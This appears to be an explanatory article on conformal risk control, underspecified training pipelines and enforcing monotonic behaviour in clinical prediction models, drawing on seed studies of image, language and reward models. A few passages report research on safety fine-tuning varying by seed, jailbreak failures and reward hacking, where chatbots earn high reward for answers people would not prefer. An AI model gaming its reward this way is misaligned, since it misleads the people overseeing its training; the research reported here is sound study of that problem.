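# Conformal risk control for aligning model properties when the training pipeline is underspecified

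## Test scores, required properties and conformal prediction

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for adjusting the output of a trained prediction model so that the average of a chosen error stays below a limit the user sets. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) proposes using it for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Most alignment research concerns chatbots and other systems that write text or act on a user's behalf, but the paper extends the term to simpler models, such as those that turn a row of patient data into a single number. It considers a user who requires a certain pattern of behaviour from a model that its developers trained only for accuracy.

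Overman and colleagues illustrated the problem with a model that predicts the chance that a patient with prostate cancer will be alive ten years after treatment. Doctors expect this chance to fall, or at least not rise, as the stage of the cancer increases, if everything else about the patient stays the same. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions but doesn't enforce this pattern.

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 85,432 patients in the United States who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiation. Their models used 23 features of each patient to predict ten-year survival. To find out what behaviour doctors require, the researchers asked five clinicians how a rise in each feature should affect survival with the other features held fixed. After further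 discussion with a clinical collaborator, they settled on nine features for which predicted survival should never rise as the feature increases. These include age, the stage of the original tumour and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein used as a marker of the disease.

The team then trained two models with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. One model could fit the data in any way. For the other, the team used an option that prevents predicted survival from rising as any of the nine features increases. On patients kept out of training, both models scored 0.77 on a standard measure called the area under the curve. This means that, given one patient who survived and one who died, each model gives the survivor the higher chance of survival about 77% of the time. But the unconstrained model's predicted survival moved both up and down as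 tumour stage increased, and did the same for the antigen level and for one grade of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

Vallon and colleagues detected this by setting the tumour stage of all 17,087 test patients to its lowest value, leaving every other feature unchanged, and averaging the model's predictions. They repeated this for each of the ten stages and plotted the averages. If the average rises from one stage to the next, the prediction must rise for at least one patient, which is a violation. A falling average doesn't rule out violations, because falls for some patients can outweigh rises for others.

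The researchers could train a second, better-behaved model because they had the data and the code, but a hospital that licenses a finished model may have neither. Overman and colleagues consider a user in this position, who cannot change the model and gets back only a prediction for each input. Such a user can judge little from a single prediction, such as a survival chance of 0.71. The fault appears only when the user enters the same patient twice with different stages. For the same reason, it is hard to use the usual method for chatbots, in which people compare outputs and developers train the model on their preferences.

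### What a test score measures

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. It includes the preparation of the data, the type of model and the fitting algorithm, and also arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random draws. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out the standard form. The pipeline receives pairs (X, Y), where X holds the features and Y is the outcome, and returns a function f that predicts Y from X. It usually picks f by trying to make the expected loss small:

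R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how bad one prediction is, and E is the average over the distribution that produced the data. With squared error, a model that predicts a hospital stay of 12 days when the patient stays 10 has a loss of (12 − 10)² = 4. If the model predicts an interval instead of a single number, the loss might be 0 when the interval contains the true outcome and 1 when it doesn't. The expected loss is then the probability that the interval misses the true outcome.

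Computing the expected loss exactly would require the full distribution, so developers estimate it with a held-out test. They set aside some data at random before training and then average the trained model's loss on it. Vallon and colleagues, for instance, kept a fifth of their patients for testing. Errors on the training data are a poor guide because a flexible model can fit that data closely and do much worse on other data. According to D'Amour and colleagues, a good result on a held-out test supports a claim about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution.

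A required property concerns the shape of the function f. There are two reasons f can score well on average and still have a bad shape.

One explanation is dilution, where an error affecting few patients barely changes the average. Suppose that 2% of patients have a certain tumour stage and that a model's predicted survival for them is too high by 0.10. This changes the model's mean absolute error by at most 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, which a developer would hardly notice. Yet the 0.10 error may be enough to give these patients a higher predicted survival than healthier ones. Rarity cannot be the full explanation, because Vallon and colleagues saw the wrong behaviour in ranges with plenty of training data as well as in sparse ones.

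The other, more fundamental reason is that the doctors' requirement compares two predictions for the same patient at two different stages, while each patient in the test set has only one recorded stage and one outcome. The test score therefore does not include this comparison, and adding more test patients only makes the estimate of the average more precise. Many pipelines are also underspecified, meaning that they could return many different models with about the same test score, so the score does not help a developer pick the one that doctors would accept.

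### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction addresses a separate problem, that a prediction alone doesn't show how far off it might be. The method surrounds each prediction with a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses. In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, the user keeps some data, called the calibration set, out of training to measure the model's errors. Unlike the test set, which is used to assess a finished procedure, the calibration set is used to determine one of the procedure's settings.

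*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the procedure for a numerical outcome. In an invented example, a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Let α be the share of misses the user will tolerate, here 0.1, and let n be the number of calibration points, here 19.

1. Train the model f on other data and then leave it alone.
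2. For each of the 19 calibration patients, compute the absolute error |Y − f(X)|, the gap in days between the actual and the predicted stay.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and compute (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up if the result is not a whole number. Here it is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error becomes the half-width of the interval. Suppose it is 3.1 days.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus the half-width. If the model predicts 7 days, the interval runs from 3.9 to 10.1 days.

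The new patient's actual stay falls inside the interval with probability at least 90%. The proof assumes only that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed list of patients, even though each draw affects the next. The assumption fails if, for example, all the calibration patients come from one hospital and the new patient comes from another with longer stays, because the new patient's stay then has a different distribution from the others.

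The model was fixed before the 19 calibration patients and the new patient entered the calculation, so if these 20 patients are exchangeable, their errors are too. Assuming for simplicity that no two errors are equal, the new patient's error, which is still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The actual stay lies inside the interval exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error, that is, when its rank among all 20 errors is 18 or lower. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

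The same argument explains the n + 1 in step 3. Intervals based on the 17th smallest error would cover 17 of the 19 calibration patients, or 89%, but the probability of covering the new patient would be only 17/20, or 85%. The argument also explains why the calibration patients must stay out of training. A model tends to fit its training points more closely than new ones, so a new error would tend to rank high among training errors, and the interval would be too narrow.

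When (n + 1)(1 − α) is not a whole number, rounding up makes the interval slightly wider than necessary. The excess is small. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give bounds on both sides:

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains Y) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper bound holds only if no errors are tied or the user breaks ties at random. With 500 calibration points and α = 0.1, the interval covers the outcome with probability between 90% and about 90.2%. With only eight points and the same α, step 3 would use the ninth smallest error, which does not exist. The half-width is then infinite by convention, and the interval contains every possible outcome. A finite interval at α = 0.1 therefore requires at least nine calibration points.

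### What the guarantee covers

The ranking argument does not depend on the quality of the model. The result holds for any fixed model and any distribution of the data, and it holds at the actual sample size, whereas many statistical results hold only approximately and for large samples. Angelopoulos and Bates ask how an arbitrarily bad model can yield a valid interval. It can because its large errors enter the calibration step and widen the interval. Suppose the hospital's model predicted a stay of zero days for everyone. Each calibration error would equal the patient's whole stay, and the half-width would be the 18th shortest of the 19 stays. The interval would still cover 90% of new patients, but the staff would learn nothing from it about any particular patient, because a useful width depends on having a good model.

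The 90% is also an average over patients, so coverage can differ between groups. If nine patients in ten have mild disease and the interval covers 95% of them, it needs to cover only 45% of the severe cases to reach 90% overall. Angelopoulos and Bates call the property marginal coverage because it averages over patients in this way.

The probability averages over calibration sets as well. A user has only one calibration set, and its 18th smallest error may be too small. For independent data without ties, the resulting interval misses more than 20% of future patients, twice the intended 10%, exactly when at least 18 of the 19 calibration errors fall among the smallest 80% of all possible errors. The probability of that is 19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹, or about 8%. A larger calibration set makes this less likely.

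Even perfect coverage would not be enough to meet the doctors' requirement on cancer stage. Split conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals by how far actual outcomes fall from the predictions, without checking whether a function that decreases with stage could fit inside them. Noisy outcomes can make the intervals far wider than such a function needs, while a user who tolerates many misses may get intervals too narrow to hold one. Unlike a test score, however, the ranking argument offers a way to choose a setting for someone else's model and to know in advance what that choice achieves on average.

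Overman and colleagues keep this advantage and change the loss. They define a required property as a set of functions, such as all functions that decrease with stage. Their loss comes from a tester, a randomised check of a few inputs that can reveal a violation. They then use conformal risk control to widen a band around the model's predictions until the expected loss is below the user's limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, used this method to extend conformal prediction to errors other than missed outcomes. The question is how much assurance such a band gives a user who cannot retrain the model, and how wide it has to be.

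## Why models with equal test scores behave differently

Overman and colleagues say a finished model may need adjusting because its training data is biased or its training pipeline is underspecified. They take the idea of underspecification from D'Amour and colleagues, who stress that equally good models can differ even when the data and the type of model stay fixed.

D'Amour and colleagues write F for all the functions that a type of model can represent, such as every possible collection of XGBoost's decision trees. The near-optimal set, F\*, contains the models in F that the pipeline could return with close to the lowest expected loss. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which of these models the developer gets. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has too many unknowns to have a single solution. Both (5, 5) and (1, 9) satisfy it, so someone who needs x to be smaller than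 y has to add that as a second condition.

The definition does not specify how close two scores must be to count as equal. A loose tolerance would include models that are simply worse, so D'Amour and colleagues check whether the models with slightly better test scores also behave better. If they do, comparing scores more closely would have been enough to find the well-behaved models.

Equal scores do put some limit on how far models can differ. Take squared error, and let f₀ be the function that gives the true average outcome for each input. Then

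R(f) = R(f₀) + E[(f(X) − f₀(X))²]

The last term is the excess loss of f. If two models each have an excess loss of at most ε, the root-mean-square gap between their predictions is at most 2√ε. With ε = 0.0004, two cancer survival models could differ by 0.04 in a typical prediction. If the true difference between two neighbouring stages is 0.02, one model may order the stages correctly while the other reverses them. The limit is also an average over the training distribution, so it does little to restrict the gap on inputs that are rare or absent there, such as a real patient's record with the stage changed by hand.

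### Structural conflict, overfitting and predictive multiplicity

A model can also behave badly because the training data reward bad behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis very well in the training images. It may also have carried information from the doctors' examination that was otherwise missing from the photographs. Any model with the best possible test score would have to use the ink, but lesions would be unmarked in a clinic that used the model to make the first diagnosis. This is a structural conflict, a mismatch between training data and intended use that makes even the best-scoring model behave wrongly.

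A developer can rerun the pipeline with a new seed to tell a structural conflict from underspecification. Under a structural conflict, both models should show the same defect. If they score equally well and only one shows it, the pipeline is underspecified. A defect that appears under every seed is less conclusive, because it may come from the data or the fitting algorithm may favour the same faulty member of F\* each time.

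A structural conflict calls for different data or for accepting a lower test score, whereas in an underspecified pipeline the developer can add a requirement and may lose nothing on the test. The prostate cancer models look like the second case, since Vallon and colleagues' constrained model scored as well as the unconstrained one. Fitting the data therefore did not require predicted survival to rise with tumour stage.

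Overfitting, where a model fits its training data much better than other data, is easier to detect because a held-out test reveals it. The members of F\* all did well on that test.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with similar accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same individuals. Two models that each classify 90% of patients correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them if they make mistakes on different patients. The related term Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event, refers to all models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen distance of the best. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls the Rashomon effect almost synonymous with underspecification, except that the Rashomon effect does not cover data unlike the training data. D'Amour and colleagues focus mainly on such data because a deployed model will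 encounter them. Their definition of underspecification also includes only models that a real pipeline could return, while a Rashomon set may contain some that no training run would find.

### An epidemic that early data cannot settle

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

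dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster counts infected people for the first few weeks and looks for the values of β and D that best fit the counts.

At the start almost everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from the early counts. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2. In a city of a million people with ten infections on day 0, the two versions predict about 545 and 543 infections on day 20, a gap far smaller than the errors in any real count.

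Later the versions diverge. The product βD is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects at the start of the epidemic. It is 3 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second. Infections stop growing when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population that is infected at that moment:

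peak share = 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD)

Infections peak at 30% of the population for a reproduction number of 3 and at about 4.5% for 1.4, so the city would need to prepare for either 300,000 or 45,000 simultaneous infections.

Testing on held-out data would not help the forecaster choose between the two versions, because both would also fit a random fifth of the early days set aside for testing. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the equations themselves, so the form of the model was exactly right. They fitted β and D by gradient descent, which improves a first guess step by step. The forecast still depended on the first guess for D, and two forecasts that fitted the early data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. In practice, they note, epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus and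 surveys of how many contacts people have.

### Stress tests and the experiments of 2020

D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests to find such differences in models with millions of parameters. These tests check a model's behaviour on inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. One type scores the model separately for each group in the test data, such as patients with different skin types. Another uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera. A third, the contrastive test, changes one thing about an input and compares the two predictions. Vallon and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they assigned every patient each tumour stage in turn.

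In each experiment, the researchers trained a model many times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data, then ran the stress tests. They looked for stress scores that varied much more than the ordinary scores, for stress results that the ordinary score did not predict, and for signs that the differences were systematic rather than just noise from a small test set. This work dates from 2020 and the models are old by current standards, but it covers an unusually wide range of applications.

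The simplest models were genetic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here the pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so researchers sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores with different choices of variant, using data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The scores performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so a score's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other.

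For images, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies correctly classified 75.9% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, plus or minus 0.11 percentage points. The team also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, which shared the same initial training on 300 million other images and differed only in their final training on ImageNet. The stress tests used distorted versions of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

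| Images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All the copies were less accurate on these images, which alone would not be a sign of underspecification. The evidence is that they also differed more from one another. On pixelated images, the standard deviation of the ResNet-50 copies' accuracy was more than 20 times as large as on ordinary images, and a copy's ordinary accuracy did not predict its accuracy on distorted images. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation was only about twice as large as on ordinary images, but two ResNet-50 copies gave different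 answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% of the ordinary test images.

The medical imaging results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values of their last training stage. Their scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but not for the new one. The scores of ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. Two skin types stood out, and the small number of images could explain the variation in one (p = 0.29) but probably not in the other, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

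For the study of gender bias, the researchers pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times on the same general text, then trained each resulting model 20 times on a specific task, which gave 100 models per task. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. For each of many occupations, the stress test compared a sentence about, for example, a doctor walking with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. If a model relies on stereotypes, the gap between its two ratings will follow the share of women in each occupation. Across the 100 models, the correlation between the gap and that share ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although their ordinary test scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate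 models were not clearly more biased in either task, so the stereotypes were not necessary for accuracy.

The last experiment used hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They suspected that the models relied on hospital routine, since staff order extra blood tests at unusual hours for patients they are worried about. The stress test shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the models' results differed more from one another. The changes reversed many decisions in each of two models that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so a developer who expected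 routines to change could have left this information out without lowering the score on that test.

### Seed studies of language and reward models

Chatbots go through more stages of training than the models of 2020, and each stage involves randomness. Developers pretrain a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it on smaller collections, partly so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

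In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on harmless question-and-answer data, with five seeds for each combination of model and data. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each one fulfilled. In the most extreme case, changing the seed moved this share from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of such a gap can come from randomness in how a model words its answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave varying results. The study did not match the models on general ability, so it shows that safety depends on the seed but not that equally capable models differ in safety.

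*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three random seeds and measured both their scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Some biases were near zero under one seed and much larger under another. MMLU scores also varied, though a little less. This fits the pattern found in 2020 but is much weaker than the 20-fold difference on pixelated images. Average biases over the three seeds were fairly stable, so the biases were not purely random.

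Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to models from 75 pretraining runs and compared which harmful requests each model failed to refuse. The patterns of failures were nearly identical for two copies of the model from one run (a correlation of 0.984) but less similar for models from two runs on the same data (0.811).

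Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that models with similar test scores responded differently to further training. They made six versions of a partly pretrained model, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining text, about 1% of the total. After the same fine-tuning, the versions scored within about one percentage point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained all six in the same way on pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the version whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the one whose pretraining ended with text about safety. This is not underspecification in the strict sense, because the pretraining data differed, but a developer who saw only the scores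 after fine-tuning would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

Reward models are closer to the prediction models that Overman and colleagues consider, because they return a number. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), researchers trained 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data and found that they diverged on other data. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than models that shared one. This divergence matters because training changes the chatbot's answers, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it was trained on.

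*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same preferences with the same settings. The models gave clearly different scores to the same answers. The gap between two answers' scores also varied from model to model, so the models did not differ only by a constant shift. But all ten shared one frozen language model and differed only in a small final layer, which was trained for half a pass through the data. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfinished training rather than from many equally good solutions.

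*PolyPythias* (2025) concluded that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. It added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and compared their performance on standard tasks, internal representations and course of training. Models in a near-optimal set are expected to perform similarly on standard tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on refusals and bias. It suggests that a new seed won't change every aspect of a language model, and that each required behaviour needs its own check.

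### The argument and three objections

The argument for distrusting a test score rests on three premises:

1. The pipeline selects models by their score on data like the training data.
2. The near-optimal set contains models with the required property and models without it.
3. Nothing else in the pipeline reliably favours the models that have the property.

If all three premises hold, a developer cannot count on getting a model with the property, even though one exists that scores just as well. The first premise describes ordinary practice. The second has to be checked for each application. It fails if every near-optimal model has the property, in which case there is no problem, or if none has it, which is a structural conflict. The third is the hardest to judge because fitting algorithms have tendencies of their own. Some tend to produce smooth functions, for example, which may be what the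 user wants. Repeated training with new seeds can show that such tendencies are too weak to ensure the property. Even then, the conclusion is only that a good score does not guarantee the property, not that most models with good scores lack it.

Better metrics would help, but each covers only what it measures. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests made for each application and note that an extra criterion narrows the set of acceptable models. When they ran 100 BERT models through a range of stress tests of language understanding, however, results on different tests were mostly only weakly related.

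Even metrics for the same quality can conflict. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on school mathematics. The model became much less harmful on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found a similar conflict for gender bias. One reward model showed almost no preference between male and female versions of the same sentence, yet it preferred the stereotyped continuation of a text about gender in roughly two thirds of cases.

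Ghazaryan and Dönmez also compared 24 reward models' scores on the standard benchmark with the size of their gender bias, and found the two unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.09). Of two models with high scores, one preferred the female version of a sentence in about 27% of pairs and the other in about 65%. These models differ in their data and design as well as their seeds, so the comparison can't show how much of the bias is due to chance in training. It does show that a high score on a general benchmark can't replace a test of a specific property. The doctors' requirement on tumour stage is easier to measure than gender bias because it states exactly which predictions to compare, but measuring a violation doesn't correct the model a hospital has licensed.

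Another proposal is to train many models and average their predictions, which often raises accuracy. Strong disagreement among the models is also a useful sign that an input is unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues averaged up to 50 ResNet-50 copies and improved the results on ordinary images and several stress tests. On pixelated images, however, the average of all 50 never beat the best single copy. Averaging works well on ordinary data because every member of F\* does well there. On a stress test, some members are much worse than others and make the averaged predictions less accurate.

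Averaging several models does not guarantee a required pattern such as the one on tumour stage. Suppose that one model lowers a patient's predicted survival by 0.02 from one stage to the next and another raises it by 0.05. Their average raises it by 0.015, which still breaks the rule. If every model in the group satisfies the rule, the average does too, but then the developer has already enforced the rule by other means. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the models share. *Helping or Herding?* reports that groups of reward models reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a chatbot gets high scores for answers that people would not prefer.

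The problem may partly fade as models and datasets grow. The bound on squared error means that near-optimal models must agree more closely as their excess loss shrinks, and more data usually shrinks it. How much this helps depends on what the data contain. Data from later weeks of the epidemic would separate the two forecasts, because the growth of infections slows much earlier in one than in the other. More thorough counts from the same early weeks would only give a more precise estimate of the growth rate, 0.2, which both forecasts share.

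The results of the image experiments were similarly mixed. BiT was larger than ResNet-50, was trained on far more images and was more accurate on every stress test. Copies of BiT varied less than copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images (a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 2.4), but more on images with changed contrast (1.9 compared with 0.8). The BiT copies shared the first stage of training, which probably made them more alike than fully separate copies would have been.

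Adding parameters can also enlarge the near-optimal set. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network with a fixed, random first layer and a second layer that learns. When such a network has more parameters than data points, many settings fit the training data perfectly. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two networks with different random first layers have the same expected loss. Yet they found a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled the error of one network and hardly affected the other. They chose the shift to do harm, so ordinary changes in the data may have milder effects. It is also an open question how far the result carries over to the largest current language models.

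More data of the same kind cannot resolve a structural conflict. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a model trained on more of them learns the bias more accurately. Overman and colleagues prove for a similar simplified network that, in this case, neither more data nor more parameters will produce the required property.

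## When biased labels make a larger model break the property

Overman and colleagues support their claim about biased outcomes with two theorems about a simplified neural network. They write each label, or recorded outcome, as

Y = g(X) + h(X) + ε

The function g is the pattern that experts expect, and it has the required property. The noise ε is random and averages to zero. The term h is the systematic error, which shifts the labels of similar inputs in the same direction. The sum g + h lacks the property.

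Incomplete records can cause such an error. Vallon and colleagues excluded patients who were alive when last contacted, less than ten years after treatment, because their ten-year survival was unknown, but kept patients who died within the ten years. In an invented example, 90 of 100 early-stage patients and 85 of 100 later-stage patients survive ten years. If hospitals lose touch with 50 of the early-stage survivors and none of the later-stage ones, the survival rate in the remaining data is 40 in 50, or 80%, for the early stage and 85% for the later one. The true rate g falls from 0.90 to 0.85, but g + h rises, because h is −0.10 at the early stage and 0 at the later one. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that their exclusions may have biased the sample, but do not expect this to change their main results much.

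### The simplified network

Overman and colleagues use a random feature model, a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights:

f(X) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, X⟩)

Here N is the number of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the d input features by its own weights wⱼ, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The weights wⱼ are random and never change. Ridge regression chooses the output weights aⱼ that minimise

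Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ²

over the n training points, where λ sets a penalty on large weights. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and g and h are polynomials, with h of the higher degree.

The researchers check whether the property needs enforcing by comparing this ordinary fit with a constrained fit, which may use only output weights that give f the property. If the ordinary fit already has the property, the two fits are identical.

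A theorem in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) describes what the ordinary fit learns. Let k be the highest degree for which n and N are both well above dᵏ. For large d and small λ, the network learns only the best approximation to g + h by a polynomial of degree k. The thresholds arise because the network needs at least as many hidden units and data points as the polynomial has coefficients. With 100 features, a polynomial of degree 2 has about 5,000 coefficients and one of degree 4 has more than 4 million.

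The proof splits the table of every hidden unit's output on every training point into two parts. The first comes from polynomials of degree up to k and involves only about dᵏ coefficients, each with a strong signal, so n data points are enough to fit them and average out the noise. The second behaves like random noise in the features and has about the same effect as a larger penalty λ. The regression therefore acts like an ordinary polynomial regression of degree k.

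The theorem also requires that n and N be far from each other and from integer powers of d, and that σ have a component of every polynomial degree. If σ lacks a component of some degree, the network cannot learn the target's component of that degree from any amount of data.

### A large network learns the error

Let r be the degree of g and s the degree of h, with s > r. For the theorem on large networks, Overman and colleagues assume that n and N are both well above dˢ. They also assume that, for some R > 0, every function the network can represent within distance R of g + h lacks the property. Distance is the root-mean-square gap over the inputs, written ‖·‖. They conclude that the ordinary fit differs from the constrained one.

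The result follows from the borrowed theorem. Because n and N are large enough for every degree up to s, f learns every part of g + h, and ‖f − (g + h)‖ shrinks towards zero as d grows. Once this distance is below R, f lacks the property. The statement omits that this conclusion, like the borrowed theorem, holds only with a probability that approaches 1, and that R must not shrink as d grows.

The assumption about R is difficult to apply on the sphere for a rule such as "predictions never fall as the first feature x₁ rises". Changing one coordinate of a point while keeping the others fixed moves the point off the sphere, unless the coordinate only changes sign, so a distance measured on the sphere misses most of the comparisons that the rule is about. Without this difficulty the assumption would seem mild, because a function that clearly breaks the rule cannot be a limit of functions that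 obey it. The assumption works better for a weaker rule, that the average prediction at each value of x₁ must not fall as x₁ rises.

### A network of intermediate size

The other theorem covers networks with N between dʳ and dˢ, trained on the same large amount of data. Overman and colleagues add two assumptions. The systematic error is small, with ‖h‖ at most ε_h. And every function that a network with N units can represent within a distance R_N of g has the property, where R_N is greater than 2ε_h. Then the ordinary fit has the property, and the constraint changes nothing. The proof bounds the distance from f to g:

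‖f − g‖² ≤ 2‖f − g − h‖² + 2‖h‖² ≤ 4‖h‖² ≤ 4ε_h²

The first step is a standard inequality. The second uses the borrowed theorem. Because the network is large enough to learn all of g, the part it fails to learn is at most h. So f lies within 2ε_h of g, which is inside the safe distance R_N.

The second step drops a remainder that vanishes only as d grows. This would be harmless if the safe distance R_N stayed well above 2ε_h, but Overman and colleagues note that R_N shrinks to zero as N grows, because a network with more units can form narrow wiggles that break the property while hardly changing the average distance. N has to grow with d, so R_N and the remainder shrink together. The proof needs a bound on how fast each one shrinks, and the paper gives none.

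Wiggles can also make a large network break the property when the labels have no systematic error. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe how a network with more units than data points and almost no regularization can fit every noisy label exactly by adding narrow spikes to a smooth function. The spikes barely affect the test error, but they can violate a requirement that the function never decrease.

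It is also only roughly true that the intermediate network learns g and ignores h. A polynomial of high degree usually has a low-degree part, and the network learns that part. For example, let g = 0.5x₁ and h = 0.05x₁⁴, with the requirement that predictions never fall as x₁ rises. For large d, x₁ is close to a standard normal variable, and the best approximation to x₁⁴ of degree 2 or 3 is 6x₁² − 3. With enough data, networks of different sizes learn the following:

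| Hidden units | Learned function | Where predictions fall as x₁ rises |
|---|---|---|
| Between d and d² | 0.5x₁ + 0.15 | Nowhere |
| Between d² and d⁴ | 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₁² − 0.15 | x₁ below −0.83 (20% of inputs) |
| Above d⁴ | 0.5x₁ + 0.05x₁⁴ | x₁ below −1.36 (9% of inputs) |

The middle network breaks the rule on more inputs than the largest one, so adding units does not always increase the number of violations. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires a small h, and here ‖h‖ is about 0.51 while ‖g‖ is 0.5.

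Misiakiewicz and Montanari's result treats n and N alike, so the amount of data can also limit what a network learns. A very large network trained on a moderate amount of data also learns only the low-degree part of g + h, apart from any spikes. If it is then trained on more data with the same labeling error, it learns the rest of h.

### The simulation with 5 and 5,000 hidden units

Overman and colleagues also simulated a case in which the error affects only some of the labels. They took a linear g that rises with x₁ at a slope β₁ and set

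h = min(M, αZx₁⁴)

where Z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and M caps the error. They trained random feature models on a large dataset, chose λ by cross-validation and plotted the average prediction against x₁. With 5 hidden units the curve rose throughout. With 5,000 it fell in some places and rose in others.

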